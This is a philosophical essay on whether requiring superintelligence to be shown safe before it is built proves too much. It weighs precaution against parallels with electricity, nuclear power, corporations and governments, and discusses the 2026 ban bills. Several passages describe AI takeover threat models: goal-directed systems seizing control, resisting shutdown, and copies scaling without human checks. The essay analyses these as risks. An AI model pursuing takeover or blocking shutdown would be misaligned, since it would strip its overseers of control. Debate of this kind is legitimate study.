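# Does the demand that superintelligence be shown safe in advance prove too much?

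## The argument and the form of the objection

The advance-safety argument holds that nobody should build superintelligence because nobody can show that it is safe before building it. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they want to build it, and in 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to forbid it.

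Critics reply that the same reasoning would have forbidden electricity, nuclear power, new human institutions and descendants smarter than their ancestors. They say people were right to go ahead with those things, so the reasoning must be bad. Philosophers call this a proves-too-much objection, which faults an argument because the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the exact claim being defended, and defenders of the safety demand do not all make the same claim.

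### The premises

In its barest form the argument runs:

1. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.
2. Nobody can show, before building superintelligence, that it is safe.
3. If a thing could cause such a catastrophe, and nobody can show beforehand that it is safe, then nobody should build it.
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence.

Premise 1 is modest because it claims only a possibility. Premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can show safety with present methods, in which case the conclusion is "not yet", or that nobody will ever be able to, in which case the conclusion is "never". The standard for "shown safe" could also be anything from a mathematical proof to a well-supported estimate that the risk is small.

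Premise 3 is a general rule of conduct. It does not mention AI, so critics can test it on nuclear power. It is a form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for restraint when serious harm is possible and has not been ruled out. These rules vary greatly in strength. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This permits action before the evidence is complete and lets governments consider cost. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, requiring them to hold back until they have shown that it is safe.

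Premise 3 is a strong form of precaution limited to catastrophes beyond recovery. This limit helps answer a common objection to strong precaution, which is that restraint has its own dangers, such as leaving a disease uncured, and nobody can prove it safe either. To use premise 3 against a ban on superintelligence, a critic would have to argue that doing without superintelligence could lead to an irrecoverable catastrophe. That argument is possible, but it is harder to make than pointing to lost benefits.

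### Who holds which version

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the most demanding version in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not provably unsolvable before they spend resources on it, yet he found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, even in principle. He defines that problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier cases and because humanity would get only one attempt at it. An engineer can verify a noughts-and-crosses program line by line, but Yampolskiy concludes that the most anyone can hope for with self-improving superintelligence is "Safer AI". He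 considers this insufficient because, where extinction is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

This argument starts from the premise that nobody has established that control is possible and concludes that control is impossible. The conclusion is far stronger than the premise, which only describes the state of research. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every mind anyone could ever design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy takes the warning seriously and tries to supply the missing impossibility arguments. The advance-safety argument does not need them if its defenders claim only that control has not yet been shown to be possible.

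Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, turned this position into a rule for companies in a GPT-4-era essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. They argue that people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Nobody can do this reliably for today's opaque systems, and a person would need to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict in detail how it would reach its goals. Hunt and Yampolskiy read the precautionary principle as requiring "positive proof of safety" before deployment, put the burden of that proof on the companies, and say that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when so much is at stake.

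Their standard is too strict. In the same passage they grant that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. If that is so, nothing anyone has ever built could meet the standard, and a critic hardly needs to look for a parallel case. Their rule also concerns deployment, whereas the advance-safety argument is against building. To extend the rule to building, they need the further claim that a superintelligence could do its damage before anyone released it. They hold something close to this, since they expect such a system to foresee and block every attempt to switch it off.

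Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, makes a weaker demand. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody currently knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend, so people should want "very strong evidence" before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He wants a massive collective effort to find a method, and does not claim that none can exist. He also argues for precaution from decision theory, by weighing benefits against harms. A medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy, for example, would not be worth a risk of everyone dying. A rule based on this weighing already allows technologies with large benefits and limited harms, so electricity is a much weaker counterexample to it.

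The best-known version of the demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025 and tens of thousands of people have signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports going ahead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, denies that this is a ban in the usual sense and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the first condition, which lets scientists decide what evidence is enough and does not demand certainty. But the second condition does not depend on evidence of safety.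 A public that distrusted the technology for other reasons, or did not want it, could keep the prohibition in force even after every scientist was satisfied. The argument for showing safety in advance therefore does not support the second condition, which needs a separate defence based on democratic consent.

### The bills of 2026

Legislators have gone further than the Statement. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. According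 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place.

So the pause has a way to end, but the ban, as its sponsors describe it, does not. The ban is also wider than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part would cover a machine no better than a capable human. The definition in the bill as unveiled, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders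 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), refers instead to exceeding human ability.

By early November neither bill had become law. The House bill was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the Senate bill was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and both had been unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, as HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reported, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, urged her party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in charge. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs after this one ends in early January 2027.

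In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It was written by ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extinction risk. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft bans the development of superintelligence, and no clause ends the ban or specifies what evidence would lift it. A developer could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary code for limiting the risk. A court judging recklessness would disregard precautions designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development.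 Because the definition depends on what a system can do, good evidence that it would behave well would probably not exempt it from the ban.

Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. On the day the bill was presented, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, though ministers were looking at narrower measures on national security.

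Most defenders of the advance-safety argument have not justified a ban with no condition for lifting it. Such a ban follows from Yampolskiy's view that safety can never be shown, but not from Bengio's view. In practice, including a condition matters less than it seems to, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. The Statement would allow development once there was scientific agreement and public support, whereas the bills would require people who wanted superintelligence to win a vote for a new law.

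### How a proves-too-much objection works

The classic example is the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm of Canterbury, made nine centuries ago. Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that God so defined exists at least in the mind of anyone who understands the words. If God existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality too, which contradicts the definition. So God exists in reality. Gaunilo applied the same steps to an island more excellent than any other. The island exists in the mind of anyone who understands the description, and it would be more excellent still if it existed in reality, so it must exist in reality. Nobody should believe in an island on such grounds, and Gaunilo thought that nobody should therefore accept Anselm's proof.

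Gaunilo did not have to say which step was wrong. This is both the method's attraction and its weakness, since a defender may still believe that the step that failed for the island works for God.

The objection to the advance-safety argument has the same structure. Write C(x) for "x could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe", S(x) for "someone can show beforehand that x is safe", and B(x) for "it is permissible to build x". Premise 3 then says:

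*For every x: if C(x) and not S(x), then not B(x).*

One counterexample refutes a universal rule. The critic needs a parallel case p, say nuclear power, for which C(p) is true, S(p) is false, and B(p) is nevertheless true. C, S and B must mean what they mean in the original argument. A technology that can kill thousands of people but cannot end humanity's prospects does not satisfy C, so it is not a counterexample.

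The third requirement is easy to get wrong. B is a claim about the decision, so to use nuclear power as a counterexample, a critic must show that the gamble was reasonable on the evidence available when engineers built the first reactors. The fact that nuclear power has not destroyed humanity so far shows only that the gamble succeeded.

Past technologies also appear in the debate as evidence for a separate, inductive argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared Yampolskiy's with those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One of LeCun's premises is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. He offers this as evidence that AI will be manageable too, and so as a reason to doubt premise 1. The proves-too-much objection challenges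 the rule and makes no forecast, so it could succeed even if superintelligence were as dangerous as Yampolskiy thinks.

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The method reconstructs the speakers' arguments from a podcast, including unstated premises, so it is a rough guide to what they believe. Still, the finding suggests that an attack on premise 3 may not address their disagreement.

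### The possible answers

A defender of the argument who faces a parallel case can do one of three things. The usual choice is to find a relevant difference, a feature that makes the reasoning hold for superintelligence but not for the parallel case. Anselm did this when he replied that his reasoning works only for that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that an island, however excellent, is not such a thing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do the same in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. They think this could take decades. They concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but call superintelligence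 "uniquely dangerous".

The difference must be relevant to whether safety has to be shown in advance. Computers run on silicon and reactors on uranium, but nobody thinks this affects whether they must be proved safe. A relevant difference either shows that the parallel case fails to satisfy C or not-S after all, or adds a condition to the rule and a reason why that condition should matter. Defenders of the argument usually name three candidates: a failure would be irreversible, the system could work against the people testing it, and usable feedback would not arrive in time.

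Another answer is to accept the conclusion in the parallel case too. Somebody might say that governments should not have built nuclear reactors when they did. This is consistent, and for some technologies it may be right, but it becomes harder to defend with each new example. If keeping premise 3 requires a person to conclude that electricity should not have been adopted, they have better reason to reject the premise.

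The defender can instead weaken the premise, for instance by requiring good evidence that the risk lies below some limit rather than proof of safety. The weaker rule allows the parallel case. It may also allow superintelligence in principle, so the defender must now argue that superintelligence fails the easier test. Scher and colleagues argue this way when they say that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their claim is about the size of the risk, so people can dispute it with evidence, and it does not depend on anyone's inability to prove a negative.

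The objection does not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. Gaunilo was a monk who believed in God but thought Anselm had failed to prove that God exists. Similarly, a critic could show that premise 3 is false, and the conclusion could still be supported on other grounds, such as Bengio's comparison of benefits and harms, which does not depend on the rule.

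## The objection from electricity and nuclear power

Critics of premise 3 usually cite electricity and nuclear power as parallel cases. The premise forbids building anything that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe unless it can first be shown to be safe. Opponents of precaution were citing both examples, along with fire, aspirin and the aeroplane, years before anyone proposed a ban on superintelligence. But they were arguing about environmental and medical regulation, and the rule they attacked was broader than premise 3, so an example that refutes that rule may not refute the premise.

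### Before the AI debate

The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris criticised the precautionary principle in a letter to *Nature* in 1999. They gave it a strong wording, which Spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) quotes. If an activity might do grave or permanent damage to people's health or surroundings, then "precautionary measures that prevent the possibility of harm shall be taken", even without proof that the activity causes the damage. Almost any activity might harm somebody, so this rule forbids almost everything. In a later paper Harris and Holm joked that it would have stopped the inventor of apple pie after the first pie, because people have choked on apple pie. They also argued that the rule is self-defeating, since it would forbid delaying a new medicine as well as introducing it.

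The two critics' wording caught on, and Spiked's *More sorry than safe* (2004), an article about the pathologist Colin Berry, who opposes the principle, calls it one of the most common definitions. But the critics wrote it in order to attack it, and it is stronger than the Rio Declaration, which lets governments consider cost. Supporters of precaution can fairly say that it misrepresents many of them, though some people do hold something like it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* cites the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. It also cites the Wingspread Declaration, in which environmentalists meeting in 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

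The philosopher Max More, who has proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace the precautionary one, drew up the longest list of parallel cases, with 23 entries. In his blog series *The Perils of Precaution*, More (2010) asked readers whether the precautionary principle would have allowed each of these past achievements. One is electrification, which in his view violates the principle at every step because it requires power plants and transmission lines and creates pollution. Another is nuclear research, where he thinks the dangers of radiation, illustrated by Marie Curie's death, would have led a cautious society to block nuclear physics, nuclear power and a method of medical imaging. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* has a similar list, running from fire and the wheel to the splitting of the atom, and adds that unforeseen consequences are often good, as when aspirin turned out to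 be a wonder drug.

Some of More's entries are weak. He includes knives and the periodic table because people can misuse them, and he wrongly says that Salk's polio vaccine contained live virus (Salk used killed virus). The bigger problem with using his list to argue against a ban on superintelligence is that, apart from nuclear research, hardly anything on it comes near the kind of catastrophe that premise 3 is about. Aeroplanes crash, patients die in surgery and early X-ray researchers died of their work. These are good counterexamples to the rule More was testing, which forbids any possibility of serious harm and is worded almost the same as Holm and Harris's.

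His account of why strong precaution fails is more useful than the list. People learn about a technology by using it. Doctors discovered some of the blood groups only by giving transfusions, and surgeons had to perform open-heart surgery before they understood it well. A rule that stops an activity until people understand it also keeps them from learning what they need to know. If the same is true of superintelligence, nobody could ever meet a demand for evidence before building it, and "not yet" would amount to "never". A defender of the "not yet" version therefore has to explain where the evidence would come from, such as weaker systems or theory.

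More also gives a case in which caution led to deaths. Rotavirus was killing 600,000 children a year when the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998. The manufacturer withdrew it after nine months because it seemed to cause a bowel obstruction. One later estimate put the risk at one extra case for every 32,000 vaccinated infants. For the next five years no rotavirus vaccine was available anywhere. More says that blocking the vaccine killed millions of children, which is probably too high. At 600,000 deaths a year, about 3 million children died in that time, so even a toll of 2 million would require the vaccine to have saved two of every three, and many of them lived in countries where it would have been slow to arrive. But the withdrawal may well have led to far more deaths than it prevented, and a rule that counts only the harm from acting would leave those deaths out.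 More does not conclude that precaution is always wrong, and he accepts that some restrictions are justified.

All of these authors ask what strict precaution would have stopped. The European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines what has happened in practice, focusing on cases in which regulators are said to have acted against a hazard that did not exist. It finds few genuine false alarms and many cases in which the hazard was real, and suggests that industry lobbying may partly explain the confusion. This is decent evidence that regulators have not usually been overcautious. It is weaker evidence about strict precaution, because a regulator who keeps a technology out entirely also prevents anyone from finding out that the alarm was false.

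### Ball's case for learning from use

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, applied this reasoning to AI in a November 2025 podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark is an MIT professor whose Future of Life Institute had just launched the Statement on Superintelligence.

Ball described how the United States has usually handled new technology. A company builds something, people use it, some of them are harmed and sue, and the courts decide who was at fault. Over the years, manufacturers, users and insurers settle on standards that reflect what went wrong, governments write those standards into law, and international bodies eventually adopt them. He expects AI to follow the same course over a decade or more. He thinks standards that grow out of experience are coherent, while standards that officials write beforehand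 tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He also thinks people who try to predict a technology's effects overstate them because they assume society will stay the same as the technology arrives. For example, he thinks anyone who had seen today's generative AI five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections and no more software engineers.

Ball worries mainly that early rules lock in mistaken assumptions, and his example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has companies test a drug on a large population and judges it by the average result. Ball says this made sense when people believed a disease was the same in every patient. Biologists now see cancer and Alzheimer's disease as varied failures of complicated biological systems. These diseases may need treatments designed for one person, and trials on large populations suit such treatments badly. The system is hard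 to change because so many businesses depend on it, including those that run the trials. Ball wants deep reform of the FDA, though he does not say the country needs no such agency.

The example shows that rules can stay in force after the science behind them has changed, but not that writing them early was the mistake. In 1962, when companies had been selling drugs for generations, Congress began to require proof that drugs work. It acted after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. The testing rules Ball complains of therefore drew a good deal on experience and followed it, roughly as he recommends, yet they still included an assumption that turned out to be wrong and was hard to remove.

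Ball has a stronger point about research. He argues that nobody can find out by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one and study it in a constrained setting. A ban would forbid this or reserve it for a group with official permission, which would then hold a monopoly on a very powerful technology. He fears tyranny more than any other outcome of AI, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely. He also expects a regulator with power over such a general technology to face pressure from every industry that AI threatens, and to block useful systems because they would put people out of work.

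Ball concedes that his method works only if someone survives to sue and someone can pay. A pandemic that did 100 trillion dollars of damage would bankrupt any AI company long before it had compensated the victims. He accepts that public policy should cover such extreme risks in advance. He is relaxed about superintelligence mainly because he puts the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, whereas Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies remain free to release whatever they build. Ball's case therefore rests on a forecast as well as a principle. Even his figure is not negligible, since a 0.01 per cent chance of eight billion deaths equals 800,000 expected deaths.

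Ball compares AI to computers, the internet and software, which governments mostly left alone and which he thinks made life much better. He also responds to the fear that AI will improve itself out of control. People have always used iron to make better iron and energy to get more energy, he says, and no such loop has ever got out of control. Tegmark replies that humans set the pace in all those loops, but not in a nuclear explosion, which is over in an instant. He agrees with Ball about the history, including that of cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after people had died. But he thinks learning from mistakes becomes a bad strategy once a single mistake can do enough damage.

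### Electricity

When companies began to sell electric light in the early 1880s, engineers already knew that the current from a dynamo could kill a person and that a badly installed wire could set fire to a building. As supply spread, linemen died on New York's overhead wires, and fires gave insurers a strong reason to care how electricians did their work. Insurers and engineers wrote competing sets of wiring rules, and in 1897 American organisations agreed on a single national code. This is very close to the sequence Ball describes.

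No one could have shown in 1882 that electricity was safe in the sense of killing no one, because it was certain to kill some people. But people could tell roughly how bad a failure would be. A fault would kill whoever touched the wire or burn down a building, perhaps a street, and the company could shut off the supply. Towns adopted electric light one at a time, so those that waited could see what happened in the others. The alternatives were gas and paraffin lamps, which also caused fires and explosions. On the evidence available then, adopting electricity was the right decision, even if the accident rate had turned out several times higher.

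The example of electricity refutes the strict rules in Holm and Harris's letter and the World Charter for Nature, since either would have kept cities on gaslight. It does not refute premise 3, because nobody had grounds to think that electric lighting might end humanity's prospects. In the notation used earlier, C(electricity) is false. A critic who says that the advance-safety argument would have forbidden electricity must therefore mean a broader version that demands proof of safety for any serious danger. Some people do make that broader demand of AI, and the example is a sound objection to it.

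Electricity is also a weaker example for Ball than it first appears. Its most widespread harm has come from the carbon dioxide that coal and gas power stations emit, which wiring codes did not address. Courts and insurers respond within months when a lineman is killed, but they took no notice of a slow change in the atmosphere for most of a century. By the time governments began to act, whole economies depended on the power stations.

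### Nuclear power

Nuclear power seems a better parallel because many people have feared it, but the critic needs a single case that both meets the catastrophe condition and was right to pursue. More's entry is for nuclear research, which includes the physics as well as the power stations. That physics also produced nuclear weapons, and an all-out nuclear war is one of the few events that might plausibly satisfy C. Nuclear technology as a whole may therefore meet the catastrophe condition, but it is far from obvious that people were right to go ahead with it, since many of them would gladly undo the invention of the bomb. Going ahead with power stations alone is much easier to defend, but the worst accident at one would contaminate a region, and humanity would carry on.

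The critics have a stronger case when they argue that excessive fear does harm. According to the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and only 194 in the three decades after it. The OECD describes a growing backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which led to particularly strict safety regulation. Where utilities burned coal instead of building reactors, people breathed the smoke. The figures do not show how much of the slowdown came from fear, because reactors had also become expensive compared with other power stations. Precaution could also be a reason to build reactors, as it was in France, which built its reactors in the 1970s partly to guard against depending on imported energy.

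Japan provided a more direct test after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when all of its nuclear power stations stopped operating. Unintended Consequences' *Should We Reevaluate the Precautionary Principle?* describes a study of the effects. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose and people used less energy. The researchers conclude that this did more harm than the meltdown, and that the government's caution caused more deaths than it prevented. If they are right, this is a strong argument against closing working reactors in a hurry. It is less relevant to whether to build a new kind of machine, because Japanese households relied on the electricity they lost, whereas nobody yet relies on a superintelligence.

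Engineers could not have shown in advance that reactors were safe by counting accidents. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said American law requires the risk of a meltdown to be below one in 10,000 years. To be 95 per cent confident from operating records alone that reactors meet this limit, engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Even if all 409 reactors that opened before Chernobyl had run for the whole 32 years, they would have accumulated only about 13,000 reactor-years, and that record would include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers instead have to calculate the risk by breaking a possible accident into steps, estimating how often each pump or valve fails, and combining the estimates. The result can be badly wrong if they have overlooked a way for the reactor to fail.

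Insurers would not carry the whole risk on the basis of such estimates. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a reactor accident and had the government cover damages beyond what private insurance would pay. Ball's sequence begins with courts and liability, but lawmakers limited liability before the country had much of a commercial nuclear industry. His own remark about extreme risks explains why, since a bad enough accident would have bankrupted the operator and left most of the victims without compensation.

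Nobody could have proved in the 1950s that power reactors were safe, and estimates of the risk were uncertain. Building the first ones was still reasonable. The main alternative was coal, and in December 1952 a smog in London, largely from coal fires, had killed thousands of people within days. A government could start with a few reactors, put them away from cities, and stop if they proved worse than expected. This judgement is less secure than the one about electricity because civil nuclear power is linked to weapons. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Someone who thinks civil programmes have made nuclear war appreciably more likely could reasonably say that the decision was wrong, and the fact that no such war has happened yet would not refute them.

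Defenders of the safety demand also say that nuclear power is a poor example of building without permission. As Tegmark pointed out to Ball, an American company must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it falls below the limit before it may begin construction. He wants the law to treat AI companies the same way. Some opponents of a ban see nuclear power similarly. A July 2026 essay in Persuasion attacking the idea of a treaty against superintelligence lists nuclear energy with railways, aviation and recombinant DNA as technologies that needed a suitable regulatory framework. Its author wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems.

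This reply is right about commercial power stations but does not cover the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, in wartime secrecy and before any licensing body existed. Later safety calculations drew on what engineers had learned by running early reactors, and regulators tightened their rules after each big accident. Nuclear power therefore fits neither Ball's account, in which formal standards come last, nor the idea that somebody established its safety before any reactor existed. The licence also requires a low calculated risk, not a proof of safety.

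Another argument in the *Persuasion* essay does address premise 3 directly. The essay suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asking which sounds more plausible. Advanced AI might help people deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or design a vaccine against every dangerous virus, so a ban could itself leave humanity open to a catastrophe. If so, building and not building are both dangerous, nobody can show that either is safe, and premise 3 gives no clear guidance. Tegmark answers that narrower systems, which people know how to control, can supply most of these benefits. He gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is superhuman at that one task. The essay's examples do not obviously require more than such systems, so they give no reason to want one that surpasses people at everything, unless the narrower tools turn out to be too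 weak.

### Complaints about the wording of the ban

Tegmark's answer works only if a ban leaves the narrower systems alone, and critics of the Sanders-Casar bill say this one would not. Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the bill would make today's AI illegal. Besides superintelligence, it bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. When its sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and that they can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list.

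Schlangen's reading is natural, but a court might decide that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, which would exclude current systems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the summary released with the 3 September announcement was broad in a different way, covering even systems that fall short of human performance if someone could easily modify them to match it. MeriTalk also compares the maximum prison sentence, 20 years, with the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If that comparison is right, it is very important that the definition not cover ordinary software.

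Schlangen's complaint is about the bill's drafting and is separate from the argument about electricity and reactors. Congress could address it by deleting the list of precursor traits or defining those traits more narrowly. More's objection would remain even if the bill described superintelligence perfectly, because he objects to the demand for proof of safety itself. Someone who thinks superintelligence must be shown safe first can still agree with everything Schlangen says about the wording.

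Ball makes both complaints in the same debate, which is one reason people treat them as one. He expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will outdo any human at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening anyone, and he fears that a statutory definition of superintelligence would ban it. Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require each company to show that its system will not cause them. That would remove the need for a definition, but companies would still have to show safety in advance, which is the requirement Ball most objects to.

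The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds the opposite combination of views. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He did not claim that it would cover systems already in use. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, and he recommended alternative wording by Anthony Aguirre. Under that wording, developers could build more capable general systems once they had demonstrated "with high assurance" to an independent authority that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus prefers this because it gives companies a standard to work towards, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the ban.

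## The objection from corporations, governments and smarter descendants

People have been creating powerful things with goals for thousands of years. They start companies, establish states and have children, and nobody proves beforehand that any of these will turn out well. A defender of the advance-safety argument can call reactors and power lines poor parallels for a machine that pursues goals, because they have no aims of their own, but that reply doesn't apply to these examples.

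### Companies

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the comparison with companies. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual reasons for expecting AI to cause an existential catastrophe ("x-risk") in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful to their owners, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals has some reason to make them consistent.
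2. If those systems got what they wanted, the result would probably be about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people intend, and most other goals give it a reason to take control of everything.
3. Systems with such goals would be able to take the future out of human hands, either quickly, through better technology and planning, or slowly, by accumulating wealth and power.

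Grace then replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies are goal-directed, because a firm that pursues revenue tends to outlast one that does not. Revenue is not what humanity values, and nobody knows how to write a charter that would make a company pursue what humanity values. A large company can do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and it can accumulate power. The same steps lead to the conclusion that companies will ruin the future. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with companies, but she says people do not generally consider those problems existentially deadly.

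The substitution is rough because her corporate version still has lines about machine learning, which make no sense for a company. She says the parts that don't carry over are not essential. She is probably right, since market competition can stand in for training by removing firms that lose money, whatever their founders intended.

However, Grace is disputing the three-step argument that catastrophe is very likely, whereas premise 1 of the advance-safety argument is only that superintelligence could cause one. The history of companies may show that the forecast is overconfident without giving any reason to doubt premise 1. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

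She also anticipates the obvious reply that companies consist of people who can rein them in, or are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. She answers that if this is why companies are tolerable, the case for AI risk should include that reason, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. This is fair, and defenders of the case have since tried to supply the missing reason.

They mainly say that a company has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Grace uses "superhuman" for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a big firm meets that standard in many fields. But no firm greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Dividing work among thousands of people lets a company design an airliner, but it helps much less with a task that needs a single train of thought. In 1999 the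 chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, employs only about one in every 4,000 people alive.

Companies also depend on their staff, who have aims of their own and can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Coordinating them takes up much of a manager's time and becomes harder as the firm grows. A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find, train and pay them, while an AI developer needs only the computers to run a thousand more copies of a model. The copies may also work much faster than people. Companies have cheated safety tests too, but they needed employees to help and keep quiet.

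Grace gives a partial answer elsewhere in the essay, arguing that people owe their power more to the society around them than to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. So an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person would not outdo a whole society, and the society could deny it wages, property and positions of authority.

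This is a good reason to doubt that the first slightly superhuman system would take over the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence would. She agrees that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. It is unclear whether people would keep up as the systems improved. A modern soldier with a machine gun could defeat a hundred Roman legionaries but could not conquer a modern city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved as well. Perhaps people with AI tools would similarly keep up with AI agents. That depends on whether the tools can be trusted, which is much of what the safety demand is about.

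### Governments and constitutions

Companies look manageable partly because governments manage them. The British East India Company was an exception. It had its own army, which eventually numbered about 260,000 soldiers, and it ruled much of India. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal through the famine of 1770, which may have killed millions of people. The British government took over its territories only in 1858, a century after the company began its conquests.

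Governments are therefore a better comparison for the most powerful AI systems, and their record is much worse. The Chinese government's policies during the Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Several governments keep nuclear arsenals and have come close to using them by mistake. Anyone who uses large organisations as evidence that powerful goal-directed things turn out all right has to include these cases. But no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted for ever.

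One reason is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government whose weapons and police ran without people would lack this check.

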